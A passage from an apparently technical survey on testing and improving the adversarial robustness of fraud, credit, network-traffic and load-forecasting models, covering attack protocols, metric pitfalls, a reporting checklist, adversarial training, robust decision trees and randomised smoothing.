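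A wide interval normally means that the forecaster is unsure, although the paper describes these as moments of "high confidence". The rule therefore picks the minutes that are hardest to predict, such as sudden peaks in use.

The tests used about two million minute-by-minute readings from one household and about 500,000 from each of 25 houses around Austin, Texas. The baseline attacked about the same share of minutes but ignored the interval widths. The table shows the root mean squared error on the attacked minutes under BIM, with readings scaled from 0 to 1.

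| Data | Budget | INTARG | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One household | 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 |
| One household | 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 |
| 25 houses | 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.100 |
| 25 houses | 0.15 | 0.289 | 0.177 |

The paper's headline figures, increases of 2.17 and 2.42 times, compare INTARG with the baseline attack, not with clean forecasts. They also cover only the attacked minutes, and INTARG attacks when the forecaster would have made large errors anyway. On the single household, tripling the attack budget raised the baseline's error by 122% but INTARG's by only 11%. Much of INTARG's error may therefore have little to do with the attack. The clean error on the same minutes would show whether this is true.

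INTARG also leaves the input clean whenever it doesn't attack, whereas a false meter reading would remain in the window for later forecasts. A detector of altered inputs did worse against INTARG than against the baseline, with an F1 score of 0.248 compared with 0.434 on the household data at the smallest budget.

### Testing with and without foresight

*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) is a good example of how to report live attacks. It compares attackers trying to stop a speech recogniser from transcribing a conversation, all with the same noise budget but with different knowledge of the future. The paper's own attack is a network that takes the last two seconds of sound and produces noise for the next half-second of speech, before anyone has spoken it. The table gives the word error rate, which can exceed 100% because wrongly inserted words count as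 errors.

| Attacker | Plain recogniser | With a noise filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| PGD on past speech, played over later speech | 20.5% | 27.7% |
| Predictive network | 80.2% | 47.0% |
| PGD on the complete recording | 100.9% | 28.0% |

Against the plain recogniser, PGD without foresight did about 10% as much damage as PGD with foresight, while the predictive network did 77% as much. A tester who only ran PGD on old data would have concluded that live attacks were nearly harmless. The comparison even favoured PGD, because it ignored the three seconds or more that PGD takes to run.

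With the noise filter, the attacker who had the complete recording did worse than the predictive network. An attacker who knows the future could always make the same changes as one who doesn't, so PGD did worse only because it failed to find them. A report should therefore use the most damaging result from any attack, live or not, as its upper bound, and even that is only an estimate if a better search might find a more damaging attack.

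For the load forecaster, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Give both attackers the same goal, budget and test period, and allow one change per reading.
2. Give the attacker with foresight the whole series, including the true load, and run the strongest search available.
3. Feed the live attacker one reading at a time. It must commit to each change before the next reading arrives and can learn only from data that predate the test. In place of the true load it can use the clean forecast, as Zhang and colleagues do.
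4. As a control, make random changes of the same size at the same times, and attack the same number of readings at random times.
5. Report the clean error and all the attack results over the whole period, as well as on the attacked readings.

Suppose the attacker with foresight lowers the average forecast by 9%, the live attacker lowers it by 3%, and the operator starts to lose money at 5%. This live attack doesn't cause a loss, but a better one could. If the attacker with foresight had lowered the forecast by only 4%, the operator would have much less reason to worry about any live attacker with the same budget.

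## Measuring robustness so that results can be trusted

After running the attacks, a tester must summarize thousands of altered records in a few numbers. The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on whether the altered records follow the rules and how the tester counts those that don't.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 frauds and the fraud model catches 900 of them, a recall of 90%. The tester runs an attack without enforcing the rules for valid payments. It flips 600 of the 900 decisions from "fraud" to "genuine", but only 150 of those 600 altered payments could exist. A second attack enforces the rules throughout its search and flips 500 of the 900.

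| Test | Frauds still caught | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | 90% | |
| Attack that ignores the rules, all flips count | 300 | 30% | 67% |
| Same attack, only feasible flips count | 750 | 75% | 17% |
| Attack that obeys the rules | 400 | 40% | 56% |

The 30% figure is too low for this attack because it counts 450 impossible payments as successes. The 75% figure is much too high because it counts those payments as failed attacks, although the attack never searched for a valid way to alter them. The third row counts as safe at least 350 of the frauds that the second attack got through.

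Even 40% may overstate recall. If the 150 feasible flips from the first attack and the 500 from the second were all different frauds, a thief who could use both attacks would get 650 through, and recall would be 25%.

### FraudBench: one model under three protocols

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, made this comparison on four public datasets. They used three protocols:

- Protocol A ignores the rules and counts every altered record.
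- Protocol B runs the same attack and then filters out the records that break a rule.
- Protocol C builds the rules into the attack. Version C1 repairs the record after every step. Version C2 also freezes the features that the attacker can't change.

For the loans, the repair recomputes the instalment from the amount, rate and term. For IEEE-CIS (online payments) and Sparkov (simulated card payments), it converts fractional category values back into a single category. The fourth dataset, CCFD, contains card payments, but its features have no individual meaning, so there are no rules to enforce and it serves as a control.

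The three types of model were a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two and a logistic regression. The main attack was CAPGD, which needs gradients, so its results cover only the network. Each feature could change by up to 0.1 after scaling, or a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical features. The original CAPGD already repairs the instalment, so protocol A must have used CAPGD without its rules.

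The main measure was PR-AUC, which is roughly the average precision at each fraud when records are sorted from the highest fraud score to the lowest. Precision at a given fraud is the share of records up to and including it that are frauds. If two of five payments are frauds and they rank first and third, PR-AUC is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83. If they rank fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 2, or about 0.33.

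The table gives the network's PR-AUC, with the average number of feasible flips over three runs in brackets.

| Dataset | Share of positives | No attack | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 20% | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |
| IEEE-CIS | 3.5% | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
| Sparkov | 0.6% | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.626 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |
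| CCFD | 0.17% | 0.683 | 0.598 (0) | 0.598 (0) | | |

On the loans, filtering left 3.7 feasible flips, while the attack that followed the rules and changed only mutable features found 2,832.3. Freezing features raised the number of feasible flips, though it might have been expected to lower it. Under C1, 73% of the flips were feasible, which implies about 2,830 flips in total, almost exactly as many as under C2. The attacker evidently didn't need the frozen features, and leaving them alone avoided breaking other rules, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

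On IEEE-CIS, the same restriction cut the feasible flips from 93.7 to 4.3 and left PR-AUC close to its clean value. The network seems to rely mostly on features that a customer can't change. But most of the dataset's features are anonymised, so any list of what a customer can change is partly guesswork. A tester with such data should repeat the attack with a longer list of changeable features.

The paper says that protocol B removes invalid records before computing PR-AUC. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, almost none of the altered records were valid, so there would have been almost nothing left to score. The published scores equal the clean ones, which suggests that the software put the original records back. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 neural networks for tabular data, does this openly and counts the restored records as correctly classified.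 This is reasonable for an attack like CAA, which is designed to produce valid records, but for an attack that ignores validity, the score mostly measures the model's performance without an attack.

### A score below chance

The attacked loan network scored 0.105, although random guessing would score 0.20, the share of positives. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, worked out the lowest possible PR-AUC. If π is the share of positives, the worst ranking puts every negative first and scores

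1 + (1 − π) · ln(1 − π) / π

For π = 0.2, this is about 0.107. The attack therefore almost completely reversed the ranking, so repaid loans looked riskier than defaulted ones.

The floor also makes percentage drops misleading. FraudBench reports a 66% drop on the loans and a 99% drop on Sparkov, but the loan network's score could hardly have fallen further. Boyd and colleagues suggest subtracting the floor from the score and dividing by the range that remains, so that the worst ranking always scores 0 and the best scores 1. By this measure, the loan network scored only about 0.23 before the attack and 0 after it.

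A reversal this complete is easier to achieve if the attack raises the scores of good loans as well as lowering those of bad ones. FraudBench appears to attack both, since it defines a flip as any test record whose prediction changes. Its results on the Sparkov payments support this. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026) reports 7,506 frauds among the same 1,296,675 payments. FraudBench tests on 2% of the data, or about 150 frauds, but one of its black-box attacks flipped 163 decisions on average, so some of those must have been for genuine payments.

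The 2,832.3 feasible flips on the loans may therefore include many good borrowers whom the model went from approving to rejecting, which no applicant would want. The comparison shows how much the protocol matters, but not how many extra defaulters would get a loan.

### Which model looks best

Zeng, Bi and colleagues compared the three types of model using Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that worsen the model's score. The table ranks the models by PR-AUC.

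| Dataset | Protocol A, best to worst | Protocol B, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Network 0.109, ensemble 0.063, XGBoost 0.037 | XGBoost 0.548, ensemble 0.516, network 0.432 |
| Loans | XGBoost 0.179, ensemble 0.139, network 0.121 | Ensemble 0.367, XGBoost 0.360, network 0.305 |
| Sparkov | XGBoost 0.109, ensemble 0.074, network 0.003 | XGBoost 0.678, network 0.625, ensemble 0.507 |
| CCFD | XGBoost 0.774, ensemble 0.728, network 0.651 | Same as A |

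A bank choosing a model for IEEE-CIS would pick the network under protocol A and XGBoost under protocol B, but neither choice is well supported. Protocol A gives models credit for resisting impossible payments. Under protocol B, 97% of the altered records for XGBoost were invalid, so the ranking is close to one without any attack. The bank needs a comparison using Square Attack under protocol C, which FraudBench did not run.

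XGBoost's lead on CCFD is also uncertain, because HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's decisions, lowered XGBoost's PR-AUC there to 0.002. HopSkipJump normally has no fixed perturbation budget, so it may have changed the inputs more than Square Attack did, but a model's rank shouldn't depend on a single attack.

### FraudBench's defence results

The defences were adversarial training, an ensemble, and input validation, which clips any value more than three standard deviations from the average. The table gives PR-AUC under protocol C2, except for CCFD, which uses protocol A.

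| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Input validation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training did best on the three datasets with rules. On the loans and IEEE-CIS, the trained network scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended network did when it was not attacked. This result may be real, but it should be tested again with a different attack, because the network was trained on CAPGD examples and then attacked with CAPGD at the same budget. FraudBench leaves stronger searches such as MOEVA to future work.

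Input validation was unlikely to help, because an attack that moves a value by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely pushes it past a limit of three standard deviations. Clipping also flattens genuine extremes, such as very large payments, which may be why it made the Sparkov network worse.

The ensemble results are hard to interpret. The ensemble contains XGBoost, which CAPGD can't attack, and the paper doesn't specify which attack it used on the ensemble under protocol C2. If that attack was stronger than the one on the network, the two columns are not comparable. The ensemble's good result on CCFD comes from test sets with about ten frauds each, so detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by about ten percentage points.

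### Black-box attacks with a repair at the end

Silva and colleagues tested a tree ensemble that classifies network traffic as normal or as one of several types of attack. It used four features of each connection: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. It classified 99.3% of 1,000 test connections correctly.

The evaluation used HopSkipJump and the similar BoundaryAttack, which both start from a record the model gets wrong and move it towards the original record while keeping the model's answer wrong. In the constrained versions, a final repair step rounds values that must be whole numbers and picks one value for each categorical field. A third attack, A2PM, was designed for tabular data and changes values within ranges and combinations that occur in the data.

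| Attack | Predictions changed, original version | Predictions changed, constrained version |
|---|---|---|
| BoundaryAttack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| A2PM | | 89.2% |

The original attacks produced invalid records, in which some columns that should hold 0 or 1 reached 247,739. The tool therefore gives such records almost no weight in two of the three parts of its robustness score, which runs from 0 to 100. With the original attacks, the model scored 83 on average ("very robust") and 73 in the worst case ("robust"). With the constrained attacks and A2PM, it scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case. A tester who used only the original attacks, which were made for images, would have approved a model that A2PM could defeat in a fifth of a second.

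Attacks that don't work also raise the average score. One attack, which estimates gradients, changed no predictions, as one would expect on tree models, but still counted towards the average. Without it, the published figures give a score of about 54 instead of 65. Anyone could make a model look safer by adding such attacks, so the worst-case score is more useful than the average.

The 9.4% for BoundaryAttack is probably also too low. The attack changed more predictions (10.9%) when it had to reach one particular class than when any wrong class would do, although the second task can't be harder. Repairing records only at the end can undo an attack that has succeeded. Silva and colleagues suggest, as future work, enforcing the rules at every step. Their repair also ignores relations between features and doesn't consider whether an attacker could change the protocol.

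### What each metric hides

Robust accuracy depends on which records it covers. Simonetto et al. and Djilani et al. both measure it as recall on the critical class, so a model that assigns every record to that class scores 100%. In TabularBench, adversarial training raised TabNet's clean accuracy on patients who died from 79.8% to 98.4%. The network may have learned to recognise these patients better, or it may just flag more people. Distinguishing between the two requires the false-alarm rate.

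Attack success rate depends on the denominator. In the opening example, 500 successes out of 900 frauds is 56%. Including the 100 frauds that the model missed anyway would make it 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* points out that robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100% only if the attack starts from correctly classified records. Transfer rates also depend on the denominator, which usually includes only records that already fooled the surrogate. If an attack fools the surrogate on 10% of records and 80% of those also fool the target, the transfer rate is 80% but the attack works on 8% of records.

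PR-AUC does not depend on the threshold at which the bank blocks payments. On CCFD, it fell from 0.683 to 0.598 even though the attack changed no decisions. It also varies with the share of frauds, so scores from months with different fraud rates are not directly comparable.

**Feasible flips** count only changes that obey the rules, so the count depends on how complete the rules are. It is hard to interpret without knowing how many records were attacked and in which direction they flipped. On the loan data, FraudBench reported 2,832.3 feasible flips from a test set of about 26,800 loans, of which roughly 5,400 were defaults.

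**Money lost** is the measure closest to what a bank cares about, but few studies report it. The tester should add up the transaction amounts after the attack has altered them, since a thief may have to spend less to avoid detection. To estimate the attacker's profit, Kireev and colleagues suggest also subtracting the expected cost of getting caught.

Wu's experiments, which involved no attacker, show that the share of fraudulent money caught can rise while PR-AUC falls. On IEEE-CIS, the 1% of payments with the highest fraud scores contained 18.8% of the fraudulent dollars. Ranking payments by score times amount raised this to 38.4%, but average precision, which is closely related to PR-AUC, fell from 0.548 to 0.307. The share of flagged dollars that were fraudulent also fell, from 89% to 33%.

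A single figure for the whole test period hides change over time. An average recall of 60% under attack could come from 80% in the first months and 40% in the last. Monthly results reveal this change, but only tests over several years can show whether a defence lasts.

The relative error deviation can make a very accurate forecaster look fragile because its clean error is small. The choice of metric can also change which model ranks higher. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets, without attacks, and found that in 31% of cases the better model depended on which of six common metrics it used.

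### Attacks designed against the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once an attacker knows about it. Suppose the bank in the opening example adds a detector of altered payments. It stops 450 of the 500 that fooled the fraud model, so recall under attack rises from 40% to 85%. But the attack made no effort to avoid the detector. An adaptive attack includes the detector in its search:

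maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · max(0, s(x + δ) − t)

Here s is the detector's suspicion score, t is the score at which it raises an alarm, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to staying below t. Because the attack must now fool two models, it might flip only 350 decisions. If the detector stops 50 of those, 300 frauds get through and recall is 60%, well below the 85% from the first test.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts how often researchers have broken proposed machine-learning defences. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors by optimising against the statistic each one used. Athalye and co-authors examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven only hid the gradients that attacks rely on. Tramèr and co-authors then broke another thirteen. Simonetto and colleagues concluded from this history that adversarial training is the only reliable type of defence, and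 they tested no others. However, much of the evidence comes from images, so it is still worth testing defences designed for payments.

The attack has to match the defence. If the bank clips extreme values, the attack should run on the model with the clipping included. If the defence adds random noise, the attack should average over many draws. If the defence blocks gradients, the tester should add a search that doesn't need them, such as MOEVA. Keeping the defence secret may help in practice, but the tester should report when a result depends on secrecy.

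### How common weak testing is

The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* covers 53 papers that introduced attacks on tabular models, nearly all first released between 2018 and 2024.

| What the paper did | Papers out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Measured how often the attack fools a model | 53 |
| Enforced at least some rules on the altered records | 44 |
| Limited which features can change | 33 |
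| Enforced relations between features | 28 |
| Enforced mutability, valid values and relations together | 13 |
| Tested the attack against a defence | 19 |
| Tested transfer to another model | 15 |

Most of these papers consider feasibility, but only a quarter enforce all three types of rule. Of the 19 that included a defence, 15 tried only one. Only one paper measured success by the money a bank would lose. Twelve papers used one dataset. According to the review's tables, only 21 of the 61 attacks have public code, which makes the rest hard to check.

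The review left out papers that mainly propose defences, so it can't show how well their authors test those defences. Its standard is also generous because it counts whether a paper addresses an issue, not how thoroughly. A paper that limits a few features and one that models every contract rule can both count as having considered feasibility.

### Splitting the data by time

FraudBench took a random tenth of each dataset and split it at random into training, validation and test data. TabularBench also split its loans at random. A model tested this way may have trained on payments made after the ones it is tested on, which never happens when a model is in actual use.

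*ERP-RiskBench* (2026) found that, on company purchase records, a random split raised the Matthews correlation coefficient by 0.08 to 0.12 compared with a split by time and group. This coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and takes all four types of right and wrong answer into account. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found a less consistent effect when predicting ad clicks. The random split raised the ROC AUC by about 0.014 in one test period, but the difference was less than 0.001 in either direction in another. A tester therefore can't correct a random-split result by subtracting a fixed amount.

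These studies did not test attacks, so they don't measure how much a random split distorts robustness results. The distortion could be larger than it is for performance without attacks, because an adversarially trained model would have been trained on altered versions of the fraud patterns in the test set, and an attacker's surrogate model would have been trained on data from the period it is later used to attack.

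A temporal split also has to allow for late labels. If a bank waits 120 days for chargebacks, a model that goes live on 1 November can learn only from payments made up to early July. The test should leave the same gap between the last training payment and the first test payment.

The order of data preparation steps also affects the results. In ERP-RiskBench, generating synthetic frauds before splitting a card-fraud dataset inflated PR-AUC by more than 0.15, because some training records had been generated from frauds in the test set. Adversarial training could cause the same leak if the tester alters records before splitting them.

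### A reporting checklist

A report on the robustness of a fraud or credit model should state the following. Most of it also applies to a forecaster, with errors in megawatts instead of flipped predictions.

1. **The attacker.** Give the goal, the knowledge, the number of queries and the class of records attacked. For fraud, attack only frauds, and test false alarms separately.
2. **The temporal split.** Give the dates of the training, validation and test data, the gap for late labels and the dates of any data the attacker used.
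3. **The rules.** List the mutable features and the rules that altered records obey, and give the share of genuine test records that pass them.
4. **The budget.** Express it in euros, hours or megawatts, and test several sizes. In TabularBench, an adversarially trained TabNet caught 91.8% of phishing addresses at a budget of 0.5 but none at a budget of 5.
5. **The attacks.** Name every attack, with its steps and running time, and say whether it obeyed the rules during the search or only at the end. Include at least one attack without gradients, and random changes as a control.
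6. **The counts.** Report how many records the attack started from, how many decisions it flipped and how many of the flips were feasible. Count a record as lost if any valid attack succeeded on it.
7. **The performance.** Give recall and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, before and after the attack. Add the money lost, and PR-AUC with the share of positives beside it.
8. **The uncertainty.** Give results by month, with the number of frauds in each, and a range for the main figures. Wu resampled whole days 1,000 times to get such ranges, because payments on the same day are related.
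9. **The defence.** Describe the attack designed against it, and what the defence costs in clean performance.
10. **Examples.** Print a few successful altered records in their original units, so that a fraud investigator can judge whether they could happen.

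## Training models to resist manipulated inputs

Models are usually hardened by adversarial training, which means training them on attacked inputs with the correct labels. A ten-step attack adds about ten gradient computations to every batch, so training takes several times as long. For records, the attack should follow the feasibility rules, or the model may learn to resist payments that nobody can make. In tests by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), an attack that ignored the rules got no bad loans past the network RLN with valid records, while the constrained adaptive attack (CAA) got every bad loan through.

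### TabularBench: five networks on five datasets

The TabularBench benchmark covers loans, phishing addresses, botnet traffic, intensive-care patients and malware. It includes more than 200 models, which use the five network designs from the CAA study, each with and without adversarial training and with several kinds of synthetic data.

The table shows the loan results before and after adversarial training. The benchmark's "accuracy" is the share of bad loans that the model catches. The last column gives the share of good loans that the model wrongly flags, calculated from the published precision and recall.

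| Loan model | Bad loans caught, no attack | Bad loans caught under CAA | Good loans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 38% → 45% |
| RLN | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 37% → 39% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 36% → 35% |
| STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 36% → 6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 35% → 0% |

TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose by 62 percentage points, and its clean accuracy, as the benchmark measures it, did not fall. But the model wrongly flagged more good loans, and its accuracy on all loans fell from 63.3% to 59.0%. RLN's robust accuracy rose by 63 points, with far fewer extra false alarms.

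TabNet collapsed because it started approving every loan. Its accuracy on all loans rose from 65.6% to 79.9% because about four in five loans are good. Its ROC AUC fell only from 0.722 to 0.656, so it still tended to rank bad loans as riskier than good ones. A lender could lower the threshold until the model flags as many good loans as before, but would then have to repeat the attacks.

After adversarial training on the patient data, TabNet made the opposite mistake and flagged nearly everyone, so it caught more of the deaths but its overall accuracy fell to 10.4%. On phishing addresses, adversarial training raised the share TabNet caught under attack from 11.0% to 91.8%, but TabNet also flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses. VIME improved less there, from 49.5% to 69.8%, but its overall accuracy barely fell, from 92.8% to 92.5%.

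Some models need little adversarial training. On the malware data, CAA reduced the detection rate by at most two percentage points even without it.

### What synthetic data adds

Simonetto and colleagues also tested whether synthetic records help. Five of their six methods use neural networks that learn to imitate the real data. The sixth, Cutmix, combines a random half of one record's features with the remaining features of another record of the same class. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic records, and during adversarial training they attacked half of each kind.

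The next table gives the share of bad loans that adversarially trained loan models catch under CAA and, in brackets, the share of good loans they flag. CTGAN and TVAE are two of the neural generators.

| Loan model | No synthetic data | CTGAN | TVAE | Cutmix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 70.3% (45%) | 78.5% (54%) | 66.5% (40%) | 71.0% (44%) |
| RLN | 63.0% (39%) | 54.3% (46%) | 64.3% (37%) | 47.0% (29%) |
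| VIME | 10.4% (35%) | 76.8% (53%) | 66.1% (39%) | 52.9% (29%) |
| STG | 12.1% (6%) | 81.2% (58%) | 67.8% (39%) | 36.2% (14%) |

CTGAN had the highest scores for three of the four networks, but these networks flagged more than half of all good loans. TVAE looks more useful. It restored the performance of VIME and STG, and all four networks caught about two thirds of bad loans under attack, with similar false-alarm rates. On botnet traffic, however, TVAE made an adversarially trained TabTransformer flag about 39% of normal connections, up from almost none.

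No method was best in all 20 combinations of network and dataset. Cutmix was best in seven, and adversarial training without synthetic data was best in four. These counts cover only the attacked class, so they favour methods that make a model flag more records. Cutmix did surprisingly well, given that it can combine one borrower's loan amount with another's instalment.

To find the cause of the collapses, the researchers compared synthetic loans from a generator that had led to a collapse with loans from two that had not. They found no clear difference, and a classifier could not tell the faulty generator's loans from those of one of the other two. Inspecting synthetic data is therefore not enough to choose a generator, so a bank has to train the models and compare them at the same false-alarm rate.

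### Feedzai: attacking the payment and updating its features

TabularBench changes the features directly. At the fraud-detection company Feedzai, Melo and colleagues attack the raw payment instead and work out how each change affects the features the bank computes. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a boosted-tree model on ordinary payments.
2. Take some of the frauds in the training set and search for changes to the amount, time, location, network or card that lower the fraud score.
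3. Update every feature that depends on the changed fields.
4. Put the altered frauds back into the training set, still labelled as fraud, and continue training.
5. Attack all the frauds in a validation set, and repeat from step 2 until the results stop improving.

Some of the updates in step 3 are simple arithmetic. If a card's total for the past hour is 1,200 and the attack cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. Updates are harder when the attack changes a payment's time, because different payments then fall into each time window. For merchants with many payments, the method looks up the average value of the feature at the new hour. For cards with few payments, a regression model estimates it. The researchers dropped the features that these models estimated badly, and this did not significantly reduce the fraud model's performance.

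The researchers interviewed fraud experts, then gave each change a cost on a scale where making every change costs 100. Hiding the network costs 3, changing the location costs 4, shifting the time costs up to 18, and changing the amount costs up to 26. A new card number costs 33, and a completely different card costs 49. A budget of 30 therefore covers a new amount and location but not a new card.

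The data were about 34 million online card payments, with ten weeks for training, the next four for validation and the last six for testing. Performance was measured as the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 1%, since a bank can't investigate many more alarms than that. Moderate attacks lowered the ordinary model's performance by about 30%, and the strongest made it no better than guessing. The hardened models withstood the attacks much better but did 4% to 7% worse on unaltered payments.

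These figures give a rough break-even point. If hardening lowers performance by 5% on all frauds and prevents a 30% loss on frauds by thieves who adapt to the model, it improves overall performance only when more than one fraud in six comes from such thieves. The break-even share is higher if the hardened model still loses some performance under attack.

Training against a larger budget didn't always help. The model trained with a budget of 30 resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets, and a budget of 65 gave about the same robustness as 82. Including time shifts made the attack search take four times as long. The bank also has to revise the costs and retrain the regression models as fraud and customer behaviour change.

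The tests used the same kind of search as the training, so a different attack might do more damage. FraudBench's best defence, adversarial training, has the same limitation.

### Choosing tree splits for the worst case

Adversarial training suits boosted trees less well than neural networks. A network can adjust all its weights after each attack, but boosting adds new trees without changing the existing ones. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the early trees remain a weak point. It cites an earlier attempt by Kantchelian and co-authors, which made trees more robust to changes in a few features but less robust to changes measured by other norms. Feedzai's method also starts from an ordinary boosted model, so it may have the same weakness.

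The alternative is to make each tree robust as it grows. An ordinary algorithm tries many thresholds for each feature and keeps the one that best separates the classes. A robust algorithm assumes an attacker will move records across the threshold, and keeps the threshold that best separates the classes after the most harmful moves.

Suppose genuine payments of 20, 40 and 150 euros and frauds of 180, 200 and 400 euros reach the same node of a decision tree, which classifies amounts above a threshold as fraud. A thief will lower the amount of a fraud by up to 60 euros.

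| Threshold | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 165 euros | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 95 euros | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The ordinary algorithm would set a threshold of 165 euros, which the thief can get past by disguising the frauds of 180 and 200 as payments of 120 and 140. The robust algorithm would set it at 95 euros, where the model catches both disguised frauds but always flags the genuine payment of 150.

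When many records are near the threshold, checking every combination of moves takes too long. Chen and colleagues check only four cases: no record moves, all the nearby records end up on the left, all end up on the right, and all swap sides. The worst of these four results is their estimate of the worst case over all combinations.

One study tested boosted trees on eleven datasets and measured the average change to an input needed to fool the model. Robust training increased this change by a factor of 2.4 to 5.2 on the three image datasets, but only by a factor of 1.15 to 2.3 on the other eight. The loss in accuracy varied widely. On one genetic dataset, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%, while the change needed to fool the model grew by only 16%. Some robust models also needed deeper trees.

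This method lets every feature rise or fall by the same scaled amount. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* sets separate limits for raising and lowering each feature. Experts rate the cost of each change as negligible, low, medium or high, and lower-cost changes get wider limits. Direction matters in the example because, if amounts could also rise by 60 euros, the genuine payment of 40 could become 100, and the threshold of 95 would classify only four payments correctly under attack.

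In detecting spam links on Twitter, the best cost-aware model made evasion 10.6 times as costly as an ordinary model. It also had higher accuracy and fewer false alarms than a model trained with equal limits for all features. Wider limits generally reduced accuracy without always adding robustness, so the limits need tuning. Setting a separate limit for each feature also ignores relations between features, such as a loan's amount and its instalment, so training may reduce accuracy to protect against impossible records.

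*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes TREANT, a method for training decision trees that accepts detailed rules about what an attacker can do but runs a slow solver for every split. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduces GROOT, which trains trees about a hundred times faster than earlier robust methods and has a setting that trades accuracy for robustness.

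### Adversarial training for forecasters

Forecasting models can also be trained on attacked windows, with the true future values as targets. Anand and Pappas trained the state-space model Spacetime this way, against an attacker who stops before setting off an alarm. The table gives the average absolute error before and after this training. The last column is the difference between the errors with and without an attack.

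| Data | No attack | Under attack | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 | 0.0572 → 0.0528 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
| Births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

On the river data, the error under attack fell by 16%, but only because the forecaster became more accurate overall. The error added by the attack nearly doubled. The traffic forecaster became slightly more robust but slightly less accurate on clean data. For births, the PGD attack had almost no effect even before adversarial training, and the study doesn't include results for the hardened model under the far more damaging scaling attack.

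The paper also reports that training against the alarm made a model about 10% more robust than training with a fixed limit on the input changes. This figure compares the error per unit of change under different attacks. The paper gives no figure for a model with neither kind of training under the same attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how much either kind helped.

A model's design also affects its robustness. Spacetime multiplies its summary of the past by a matrix at every step. If this increases the effect of a false reading by 5% an hour, the effect grows about 60-fold over an 84-hour window, whereas about 1% remains if the effect shrinks by 5% an hour. Anand and Pappas therefore recommend keeping the model stable, so that these effects shrink over time. An operator can check this without running an attack.

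Zhang and colleagues suggest that sparse designs and pretraining on several tasks may make pretrained forecasters more robust. The evidence for the second is better, because UniTS, which was pretrained this way, held up well under both PGD and SimBA, while the sparse model TimeMoE did much worse under SimBA than under PGD.

Operators can also try to clean the input before it reaches the forecaster. *INTARG* cites a study that cleaned the inputs of a power-system event classifier with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) proposes a multi-agent system that finds and repairs manipulated inputs to energy forecasters. Like any defence, cleaning should be tested against attacks designed to account for it.

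### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no retraining. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) applies it to DeepAR, which forecasts a range of possible futures. The method adds random noise to every reading in the input window, draws one forecast, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. Together, the forecasts form the smoothed prediction. A false reading has less influence because the random noise partly masks it.

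In tests on exchange rates, road traffic, electricity use and a collection of daily series, smoothing usually reduced the error under moderate and strong attacks, but sometimes made forecasts slightly worse under weak ones. The noise had a standard deviation of half the reading, or 250 megawatts for a 500-megawatt load. Training on noisy data helped more consistently and also tended to improve forecasts when there was no attack. Combining the two sometimes worked best against strong attacks. Operators could try noisy training first, and add smoothing if they can run the forecaster many times for each prediction.

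Yoon and colleagues also tested a single false reading at the end of the window, between a tenth and ten times the true value. This resembles an attack by someone who has just gained control of a meter. Adding noise to the newest readings, and to the forecasts that the model feeds back into itself, often kept the rest of the forecast more stable when the false value was extreme.

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) extends smoothing to models that read several series at once.

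### What a certificate guarantees

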